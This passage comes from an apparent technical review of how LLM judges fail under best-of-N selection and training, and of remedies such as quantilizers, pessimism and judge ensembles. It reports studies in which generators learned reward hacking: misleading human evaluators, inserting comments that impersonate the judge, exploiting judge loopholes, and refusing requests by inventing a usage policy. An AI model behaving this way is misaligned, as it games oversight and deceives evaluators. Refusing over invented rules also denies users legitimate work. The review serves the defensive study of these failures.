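| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |

Zhou concludes that training builds a blind spot that judges share. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because judges tend to make the same mistakes anyway. After training, the verdicts of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma on wrong answers had pairwise correlations of 0.29 to 0.38. If training had only increased the share of answers that the Qwen judge accepts, correlations of this size would imply a rise of 8 to 10 points in Llama's false positive rate and 7 to 9 points in Gemma's. The actual rises were 9 and 15 points, so only the Gemma result needs further explanation. Researchers should make this comparison before treating transfer between judges as a sign of extremal failure.

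Since the generator and judge were the same model, training might have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more convincing. Zhou tested this by having a frozen copy of the untrained judge score the answers to 128 test questions. Its false positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89. When Zhou repeated the test, the rate rose from 0.44 to 0.93 with an 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.60 to 0.89 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

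Another control used the same method and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy barely changed. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval, not from DPO alone.

### How large the gap can get

If the generator's accuracy is $a$, the gap between approval and accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,\text{FPR} - a\,(1-\text{TPR}) \le 1-a.$$

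This bound is true by arithmetic, since approval cannot exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is an empirical prediction only if $a$ is the accuracy *before* training, because it then assumes that training will not make the generator less accurate.

With reasoning switched off, training brought the gap to 0.735, close to the limit of 0.791. With reasoning on, the gap reached 0.086. The limit there was 0.164, because the generator was right 83.6% of the time on a related test set. The gap can only be small on tasks that a capable generator does well, but the judge still accepted 54% of the generator's wrong answers after training.

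The experiment lowered accuracy on a fixed set of problems by switching off reasoning, which few users would do. The models were also small, at most 14 billion parameters, and results varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Classifying the two results

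Zhou does not sort these results by Garrabrant's categories, so the classification that follows is an interpretation and not a finding of the paper.

The programming result looks like regressional failure. The candidates came from an untrained generator, and as N increased, approval rose while quality stayed nearly flat. The Gaussian model predicts this pattern when the judge can barely tell better answers from worse ones to the same prompt. There is no selection at N = 1, so the gap between approval and quality there is ordinary leniency.

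Extremal failure fits the mathematics result better. Training moved the generator's answers into a region where the judge approves almost everything, and the effect carried over to new questions. DPO can do this without any intent on the generator's part. The fit is imperfect because the region was not far from the generator's original answers. The judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers before training.

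By Garrabrant's test, training is also an intervention, because it changes the process that writes the candidates. The failure would be causal if training had added a feature such as length or a confident tone. Zhou found that after training, the accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and had a clean structure but faulty arithmetic, so padding is an unlikely explanation.

### Having the judge answer first

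Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain had left the false positive rate at 0.719. Making it write its answer first lowered the rate to 0.012, even though it could still see the candidate. That sample had only about 90 wrong answers, so 0.012 amounts to one accepted error. But the rate was equally low on the full test set when the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

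A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems with its reasoning on, which gives a limit of about 7%. The judge's false positive rate was 71.9% when it was instructed to recompute the answer, so the candidate was influencing the answer the judge was supposed to reach independently.

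The method also prevented false approvals when used as a training reward. Across three runs, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidates accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the generator's accuracy stayed about the same.

Having the judge commit to its own solution first fails when the judge cannot solve the task. In the programming experiment, committing first reduced the gap at N = 16 from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. Most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong, so it had nothing reliable to compare the candidates with.

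The mathematics experiment was an unusually favourable test because the judge could reason and was right 93% of the time, while the generator could not reason and was right about 20% of the time. A user in that position would do better to take the judge's answer and ignore the generator. The remedy helps least when the generator can solve problems that the judge cannot, which is when a judge is most needed. It also requires a final answer that the judge can compare with its own, which an essay does not have.

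### How selection pressure passes into the generator

If a developer trains a generator on the outputs a judge selects, the selection pressure stays in the generator after training ends. *BOND* (2024), which describes a way to train a model to imitate its own best-of-N outputs, gives the arithmetic. If training reproduces the winner's distribution exactly, every new draw has a rank below $u$ with probability $u^N$, and the best of N new draws does so with probability

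$$\left(u^N\right)^N = u^{N^2}.$$

Two rounds with the same N are therefore equivalent to best-of-$N^2$ from the original generator, and M rounds to best-of-$N^M$. After four rounds with N = 4, a single draw is equivalent to best-of-256. If a user then takes the best of 16 draws, the result is equivalent to best-of-4,096, or about 7.3 nats of pressure, of which the user's own step accounts for at most 1.8.

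In Gans's example with three outputs, the best choice for the untrained generator is N = 4, with an expected quality of 0.84. If the developer has already trained the generator to imitate best-of-16 under the same judge, a user who chooses N = 4 gets the equivalent of best-of-64, and expected quality falls to 0.54. The best choice is then a single draw, with an expected quality of 0.76.

Real training does not copy the distribution this exactly, and it passes on some of the judge's errors more than others. The generator learns little about the next question from a lucky score on one answer, but it can learn from an error that recurs across questions, such as the judge's approval of any well-structured calculation. Training therefore tends to filter out the random errors behind regressional failure and keep the systematic ones.

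The transfer can also be harmless. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) trained a generator with DPO on GSM8K. Success required both the right number and the right format, and one part of the judge scored the format.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of a single draw | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| Problems with a success among 16 draws | 87.2% | 93.3% |
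| Success rate of the selected answer, N = 16 | 73.4% | 67.3% |
| Recovery | 76% | 9% |

Recovery is Landesberg's measure of how much of the possible gain is achieved by selecting with the judge. Single draws became twice as good, but best-of-16 became slightly worse in absolute terms. The format scorer's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, fell from 0.919 to 0.506.

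The scorer had hardly changed. Before training, only 16% of failures had the right format, so a format check could reject most of them. Afterwards 96% did. The scorer still ranked successes above badly formatted failures 99.5% of the time, but it was no better than chance on the rest:

$$0.04 \times 0.995 + 0.96 \times 0.489 \approx 0.51.$$

The generator had learned all it could from this scorer, and further selection by format was close to random. A judge that selected well before training can therefore be useless afterwards, even if nothing has exploited it.

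### Which of the judge's errors training finds

A generator may learn to exploit a lesser error of the judge before its worst one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each kind, they multiplied how often the generator produced it by how often the judge accepted it (the false positive rate). The generator came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The kind it exploited first had the highest product in all 12, but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

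An untrained generator almost never writes such answers. They made up 19 of 174,760 responses, so best-of-16 would include one on fewer than one problem in 500. Starting from that rate, they did not come to dominate during training, and the researchers had to plant them in an earlier round of fine-tuning to study the effect. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rule about which error comes first than for how often exploitation arises naturally.

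Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, because of how the training method, GRPO, assigns credit. GRPO compares eight answers to the same problem and standardises their rewards. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets a weight of about 2.5, whereas if it accepts six, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only one rewarded, so it strongly influences the generator.

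Wrongly accepted answers matter most here, because a generator gains nothing from a right answer that the judge rejects. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter generator trained against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every output. One checker that accepted too readily lowered the true reward in every replication run, and another such checker did more damage.

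### People and stronger judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training has the same effect on human judges. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generator on a reward that imitates human ratings. They used 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to check the answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

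| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest unit tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift towards harder problems cannot explain the rise. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so reduced effort does not explain it either. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often.

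What the generator learned from an automatic reward carried over to the evaluators, who had taken no part in the training. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five tests. The training reward consisted of two simple tests, chosen because people tend to write tests like that, and this resemblance probably explains much of the transfer. The study does not show how the result would change if evaluators had more time or the outputs came from current models.

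A weak generator can also learn to fool much stronger judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before scoring. The generator learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, preferred the generator's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

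Errors that fool one judge do not always fool another, however. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small generators against several judges and gave the resulting wrong answers to a Llama judge. Errors that had fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge fooled Llama hardly more often than usual, while those that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more often. This may be because a better judge catches the errors that only weak judges miss, so the errors that get past it are ones that other judges also miss.

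### Does a more capable generator exploit more?

In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) expect exploitation to escalate as models become more capable. The experiments that vary the generator's size give little support for this so far.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each answer against a list of criteria. They measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge since the previous checkpoint that three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for all three sizes. Using a better judge made far more difference than changing the generator's size. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge for the smallest generator,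 the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Wang's study tested 12 pairings of generators with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 to 8 billion. No pairing improved average accuracy by more than 4 points, while the judge's approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training accepted fewer wrong answers by the end.

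The judge's own quality mattered more than its lead over the generator. A 3-billion-parameter judge paired with the smaller generator had a larger lead than a 7-billion-parameter judge paired with the larger one, yet training overcame the 3-billion-parameter judge about three times as fast. Twelve pairings are too few to settle the question, and both generators are tiny by current standards. The smaller generator also failed to improve clearly when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so its flat accuracy is not due to the judge.

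*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a more capable generator, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the competition-style mathematics problems, and the generator started slightly below that. Training on the judge's approval first raised the generator's accuracy to 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for training on the answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. The generator had real improvements to make before it began exploiting the judge, whereas Zhou's generator apparently had none.

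The generator began to exploit the judge blatantly, inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the exploitation began sooner.

Greater ability can reduce exploitation if it makes honest success easier. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), models bluffed less if they were better at producing answers a program could verify. Together these results suggest that the judge's quality and the training reward matter more than the generator's size, at least over the range these experiments cover.

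### The leading failure in four cases

When a generator has not been trained on this judge or a similar one, regressional failure dominates at ordinary values of N, and its size depends on how accurately the judge compares answers to the same prompt. With a useful judge, extra candidates keep helping. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), an independent model graded the answers that judges selected from a frozen generator, and the average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at N = 4 to 17.2 at N = 40. Extremal failure becomes likely only at large N or when bad outputs with high scores are common. Few capable models meet the training condition, because their developers have usually trained them on human or model approval.

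When a strong sampler works on hard tasks, regressional failure probably still dominates, but averaging repeated scores may not reduce it, since a convincing mistake can fool the judge every time. Selection then helps little, and it does harm if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, which can happen when right answers are harder to follow. Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones. Only 15% of accepted answers are right, so the user would do better to ignore the judge. The failure is now extremal, because the usual link between score and quality has reversed.

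When the generator has been trained on the judge, extremal failure dominates, because training makes outputs common that selection alone would rarely have reached. Causal failure often occurs too, as with the comments impersonating the judge, which raise the score without improving the mathematics. The user's choice of N matters less, since training has already applied most of the optimization pressure and even a single output reflects it. Lowering N to 1 would not have changed Zhou's result after training.

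When the generator aims at the judge, adversarial failure dominates, although the generator may exploit any of the other three failures to achieve it. Telling the generator that the judge has changed can distinguish this case from the previous one, because only a generator that aims at the judge adapts without further training. False positive rates cannot distinguish the two cases.

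## Limiting selection and combining judges

Remedies for Goodhart failures either limit how strongly the judge's score drives the choice or make the score more accurate. Limits mainly reduce extremal failure, because a rare and badly misjudged output is then less likely to be selected. Averaging several judges mainly reduces regressional failure, because independent noise cancels. Neither helps when all the judges make the same mistake about outputs the generator often produces.

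### Finding a good N

The simplest way to limit selection is to keep N moderate. The judge score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so finding the best N requires some trusted labels. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues use the same labelled sample to evaluate every N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of ordinary outputs, each with a judge score and a trusted quality score, and replaces each judge score by its rank $u$ between 0 and 1. If $r(u)$ is the average quality at rank $u$, the winner's expected quality is the average of $r(u)$ under the density $Nu^{N-1}$. It stops changing with N where

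$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor $1 + N\ln u$ is positive for ranks above $e^{-1/N}$ and negative below. At N = 16, increasing N slightly shifts weight from the bottom 94% of outputs to the top 6%. This is worthwhile if the outputs that gain weight are better than those that lose it.

Expected quality can rise, fall and rise again as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it changes direction at most once for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose that the bottom half of outputs by judge score are worthless, the next 40% are good, the next 9.9% are worthless and the top 0.1% are good. The winner is then good 61% of the time at N = 3, 5% at N = 40 and 99% at N = 5,000. Khalaf and colleagues' statement holds if average quality, as a function of rank, changes direction at most once. Otherwise, a search for the best N that stops at the first peak may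 miss a higher one.

Labelling outputs at random is wasteful, because few of them would win at large N. A random sample of 200 outputs has only an 18% chance of including one in the top thousandth by judge score. Scoring with the judge is cheap, so it is better to score many outputs and use most of the labels on the highest-ranked ones. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger, more expensive judge could supply the labels. If it shares some of the ordinary judge's errors, however, the estimated peak may fall at too large an N.

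The labels don't have to locate the peak exactly. Under the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N, missing the peak by 25% in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, loses only about 6% of the peak gain. If the peak is near N = 150, any N from about 25 to 1,400 falls within that margin. Quality on a single prompt can be much more sensitive to N, but the law suggests choosing a smaller N when unsure, since this loses little quality and saves computation.

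Aouad and colleagues advise increasing N, the number of candidates, as the judge's training data grows, which is the closest thing to a stopping rule when there are no labels. Ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly three to ten times as many candidates, but the advice doesn't include a starting value for N.

### Choosing at random among high scorers

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution instead of taking the maximum. For a language model, the base distribution can be its ordinary outputs.

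Let $H(y) \ge 0$ be some harm that the judge score ignores, and let $\gamma(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under the base distribution. The quantilizer makes each output in the top fraction $1/q$ times as likely and never returns any other, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[H] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{y \,\in\, \text{top } q} \gamma(y)H(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[H].$$

With $q = 0.1$, expected harm is at most ten times its ordinary level, however badly the score misrepresents it.

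Best-of-N has the same guarantee with N in place of $1/q$, because an output of probability $\gamma(y)$ appears among N draws with probability at most $N\gamma(y)$. But the quantilizer gets the highest average judge score possible under such a guarantee. If scores are normally distributed, the top sixteenth average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.77 for the winner of best-of-16. The quantilizer requires more sampling, however. To approximate this one, a user might draw 160 candidates and pick one of the top ten at random.

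According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's work, the guarantee depends heavily on the base distribution, and quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that takes ten successive steps, each from the top tenth of its options, can make a harmful sequence ten billion times more likely than under the base distribution, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on the expected harm.

*Soft best-of-N* is another way to weaken selection for high scores. It draws N candidates and returns candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its judge score. With $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues convert scores to ranks and show that, at the best $\lambda$, score and quality have zero covariance among the selected outputs, so raising $\lambda$ further no longer improves quality.

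They tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. The judge score equalled true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where quality fell as the score rose. Even when only the top 5% were affected, soft best-of-N with the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-N for N ≈ 50 and above. They built this failure into the data and tuned $\lambda$ on the true scores, so the result shows how much the method can gain when a user knows how the judge fails.

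A more realistic test used judges with 44 million parameters, trained on preferences from a gold reward model. When quality rose and then fell, tuning either N or $\lambda$ avoided the fall. When the judge's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, at which the judge has no effect on selection.

### Pessimism about the judge's errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much quality can be lost when an imperfect judge selects outputs. Let $\varepsilon$ be the judge's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs. Best-of-N makes each output at most N times as likely as the generator does, so the mean squared error on the winners is at most $N\varepsilon^2$ and the average error at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit on the average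 error is 0.2 at N = 16 and reaches 1, the largest error possible on that scale, at N = 400.

They compare the winner with the outputs of some better way of answering, and call the difference in quality *regret*. Let $C$ be the average, over those better outputs, of how many times likelier they are than under the generator. For scores between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

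$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term shrinks as more draws make a good candidate more likely, and the second grows as selection favors more of the judge's errors. They balance at $N \approx (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, where regret is of the order of $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. No method can guarantee regret below about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these formulas give roughly 0.1 for best-of-N at N = 100 and 0.03 for the best possible method.

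Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the lower figure. It has a parameter $\beta$ that controls caution, and $R$ is the highest possible score.

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the cut-off $c$ at which the average of $\max\{(s-c)/\beta,\, 0\}$ over the candidates is 1.
3. Go through the candidates in turn. Accept one that scores $s$ with probability $(s-c)/(R-c)$, or never if it scores below the cut-off.
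4. Return the first accepted candidate, or a fresh random draw if there is none.

A larger $\beta$ lowers the cut-off and keeps the result closer to the generator's ordinary outputs. An output's probability grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. In soft best-of-N with unlimited candidates, the probability grows exponentially with the score, as it does under a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty may give little protection against heavy-tailed errors.

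The algorithm is pessimistic in that it limits how far selection can favour any output, in case the judge's errors are concentrated on the favoured ones. It doesn't estimate how uncertain the judge is about each candidate. With $\beta \approx \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, regret is of the order of $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ for every sufficiently large N. More sampling can still lower quality a little, but not below the guaranteed level.

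Huang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of questions, using a small generator, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models as judges. The results below are for GSM8K, with 8,192 candidates per question.

| Judge | Gain in accuracy, best-of-N | Gain in accuracy, pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% ± 1.1 | +0.9% ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% ± 1.1 | +5.6% ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% ± 1.0 | +12.0% ± 0.9 |
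| ARMO-RM (7B) | +13.1% ± 1.0 | +12.4% ± 0.9 |

Pessimism had a higher average than best-of-N in eight of the twelve combinations of judge and question set, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers chose the best $\beta$ for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. With the weakest judge, pessimism prevented the loss but did not clearly improve on a single draw. Huang and colleagues suspect that pessimism has little advantage when answers are either right or wrong, because a well-chosen N is then close to optimal in theory too.

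Gans's example with three outputs shows what the limits can do when the judge badly overrates a rare output. Each row uses the setting that gives the highest true quality, and the last three methods draw many candidates.

| Method | Best setting | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single draw | – | 0.743 |
| Best-of-N | N = 4 | 0.844 |
| Soft best-of-N | λ ≈ 29 | 0.862 |
| Pessimism | β ≈ 0.07 | 0.878 |
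| Quantilizer | Top 51% | 0.880 |

The most any method could achieve is 0.9. A poor setting can undo the benefit, since a quantilizer that picks from the top 2% always returns the bad output. Pessimism is less sensitive to its setting here, and still achieves 0.86 with $\beta = 0.01$. But a good choice of $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which a user can't know without some trusted labels.

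### Retraining the judge

When a generator trains against a judge, developers can periodically label the generator's new outputs and retrain the judge on them. This directly targets extremal failure, because the new training data includes kinds of outputs that the old judge wasn't trained on.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their law for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. (This $\beta$ is their coefficient for the decline in quality, not the caution parameter above.) Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new judge for each. Every round then adds $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

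$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

Retraining therefore adds $\beta d\log k$ and leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged. Under Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the coefficients, retraining reduces extremal failure but not regressional failure, because each new judge is as noisy as the last.

The calculation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The second assumption has some support, since KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The first is a much stronger assumption. With one judge, quality peaks at some distance $d^*$. With $k$ judges, the formula puts the peak at $kd^*$ and makes it $k$ times as high, as if the generator always had as much left to learn as it did at the start. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, and they leave testing it to future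 work.

In a small experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar, regularly refitting the judge kept a generator from collapsing into code fragments, which is consistent with the calculation. But refitting requires a supply of trusted labels, and an agent that targets the judge can look for new weaknesses after every round.

### Averaging several judges

Suppose that $J$ judges each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error has $J$ terms of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ terms of $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $J^2$, which gives

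$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With five judges and $\rho = 0.5$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.6\,\sigma^2$, the same as for about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges at this correlation cannot reduce the variance below $0.5\,\sigma^2$.

For a single judge whose noise varies as much as quality does, the Gaussian model gives these results at N = 16.

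| Judges | Noise variance | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1.25 |
| Five, correlation 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.40 |
| Five, independent | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 |

One judge with about 25 candidates would also achieve 1.40. Against ordinary noise, adding four correlated judges therefore helps about as much as adding nine candidates, and adding the candidates may take fewer resources.

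Combining judges can protect better against rare, large errors that only one of them makes, but a plain average does this poorly. If one judge in five overrates an answer by 20 points, the average rises by 4, which is enough to beat nearly any accurately scored answer. The minimum of the five scores rises only if every judge overrates the answer. Coste and colleagues (2023) compared averages with conservative rules like this one and found that the conservative rules could greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when the training labels were noisy.

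Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that groups of reward models held up better under optimisation when they were built on separately pretrained models than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But even the more diverse groups had some failures in common, and optimisation still led to outputs that exploited them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) report both findings in their review of earlier work in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli, in which the votes of nine leading models from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the formula above, this implies an average correlation of about 0.44.

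### What disagreement can reveal

Disagreement between judges is an incomplete warning sign. Afrin and Shihab show this by splitting each judge's error into the group's average error and that judge's departure from the average. Disagreement depends only on the departures, but the average error decides which candidate wins. With five judges and $\rho = 0.5$, disagreement reflects 40% of the error variance, and the other 60% remains in the averaged score.

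Without further assumptions, no calculation on the judges' scores can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose five judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five judges may overrate it by 3, and the scores would be identical in either case.

Discarding answers on which judges disagree may remove difficult but honest work and keep the answers that fool every judge. Disagreement can still identify ambiguous prompts, although Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that using it to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing at random.

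Afrin and Shihab also limit how much harm the average error can do when the judges select from K candidates. They assume that the average error $z$ has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. For any $t > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max z] \le \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}[e^{tz_k}]\right) \le \frac{\log K}{t} + \frac{tv}{2}.$$

The best choice of $t$ gives $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. Because the winner has the highest average score, it can be worse than the best candidate only by as much as the judges overrated it relative to that candidate. This is at most the gap between the largest and smallest errors, so the expected regret is at most

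$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

Unlike the Gaussian model, this bound holds even if errors depend on quality. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by only 41%. But it is very loose. For five judges with $v = 0.6$ and K = 16, it allows a regret of 3.6 standard deviations of quality, while the Gaussian model gives 0.37. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normal errors, regret never exceeded 12% of the bound.

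The bound also doesn't guarantee that selection helps. If quality is normal with variance 1, the best of K candidates is expected to exceed the mean by about $\sqrt{2\log K}$. The bound grows more slowly than that only if $v$ is below 0.25, and combining correlated judges may never bring $v$ that low.

### An audit with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three families on answers from two small generators, using another reward model to measure quality. They compared one judge with a panel of four, each choosing among 32 candidates.

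| Generator | Overstatement, one judge → four | Regret, one judge → four |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.19 → 0.80 | 1.80 → 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1.27 → 0.69 | 1.72 → 1.45 |

The panel's scores were much less inflated, but its choices improved less. The four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. This figure may be an underestimate, because any error in the reward model that measured quality looks like an error shared by all the judges.

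A second audit avoided this problem by using GSM8K mathematics problems with known answers. It tested all 31 possible panels of the five judges, each choosing among 32 answers from a generator that was right 3% of the time. On 120 test problems, the five-judge average picked a right answer 10% of the time, about 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). A perfect judge would have picked one about 37% of the time, so the five judges together achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over the generator's 3%.

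Afrin and Shihab also compared the plain average with five alternatives, including the minimum score and weights based on the judges' correlations. None was clearly better at picking right answers. This doesn't contradict the results of Coste and colleagues, since 32 answers from an untrained generator may contain few of the extreme errors that conservative rules are designed to catch. The audit also had so few right answers available that it could have missed moderate differences.

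### Outside checks

Since the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share, the evidence has to come from a source that fails in different ways, such as running a program, consulting a reference or asking a person with relevant expertise. A judge that commits to its own answer before judging can supply new evidence if it can solve the task, and an opponent in a debate may point out a flaw that the judge missed. Training a judge to ignore style removes only the errors that the training covers.

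The value of a second check depends on how independent its mistakes are of the first judge's. In the earlier case, a strong generator at the edge of its ability is right 20% of the time, and its judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose a second check with the same acceptance rates must also approve each answer.

| Second check | Wrong answers that pass both | Share of accepted answers that are right |
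|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the judge's | 9% | 71% |
| Accepts 60% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted | 18% | 56% |
| Same verdict as the judge every time | 30% | 44% |

The first two rows assume that the check's verdicts on right answers are independent of the judge's.

An outside check can also measure the judges' shared error, but the check's own noise makes that error look more variable than it is. If the check measures quality with error $\eta$, the judges' average error appears to be $z - \eta$ instead of $z$, which raises its apparent variance by the variance of $\eta$. For example, a true variance of 0.6 would look like 1.1 if $\eta$ had a variance of 0.5.

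Two checks solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. One gives $z - \eta_1$ and the other gives $z - \eta_2$, and their covariance is then exactly the variance of $z$. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations, this estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625 however noisy the checks were.

Two language models are unlikely to be independent enough, so Afrin and Shihab recommend checks that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact test and a separate judge. When they compared two reward models from different families as checks, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. It is therefore unclear whether either model measured quality at all on open-ended work.

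Turning such measurements into a guarantee takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on selection error that needs only bounded scores and two suitable checks. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance estimate was 0.017, so the limit was too loose to rule anything out. They calculated that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

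For most users, applying the outside check to a random sample of winners is more practical. About 400 checked winners are enough to estimate the share of good ones to within five percentage points. However, the check must not be used to choose the winners, because selection would then favour its errors too, and measuring quality would require another check.

### When the generator adapts to the judge

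All these guarantees apply to a particular distribution of candidates, and training the generator against the judge changes that distribution. The quantilizer limits harm relative to what the generator ordinarily produces, Huang and colleagues measure $\varepsilon$ on the generator's ordinary outputs, and Afrin and Shihab's variance also comes from a fixed source of candidates.

In Gans's example, a quantilizer that picks from the top 51% of outputs has an expected quality of 0.88. If a developer trains the generator to imitate best-of-16 under the same judge, the bad output rises from 2% to 28% of ordinary outputs. The same quantilizer then has an expected quality of 0.63, compared with 0.76 for a single draw. The mathematical guarantee still holds, but the baseline harm it refers to is 14 times as high.

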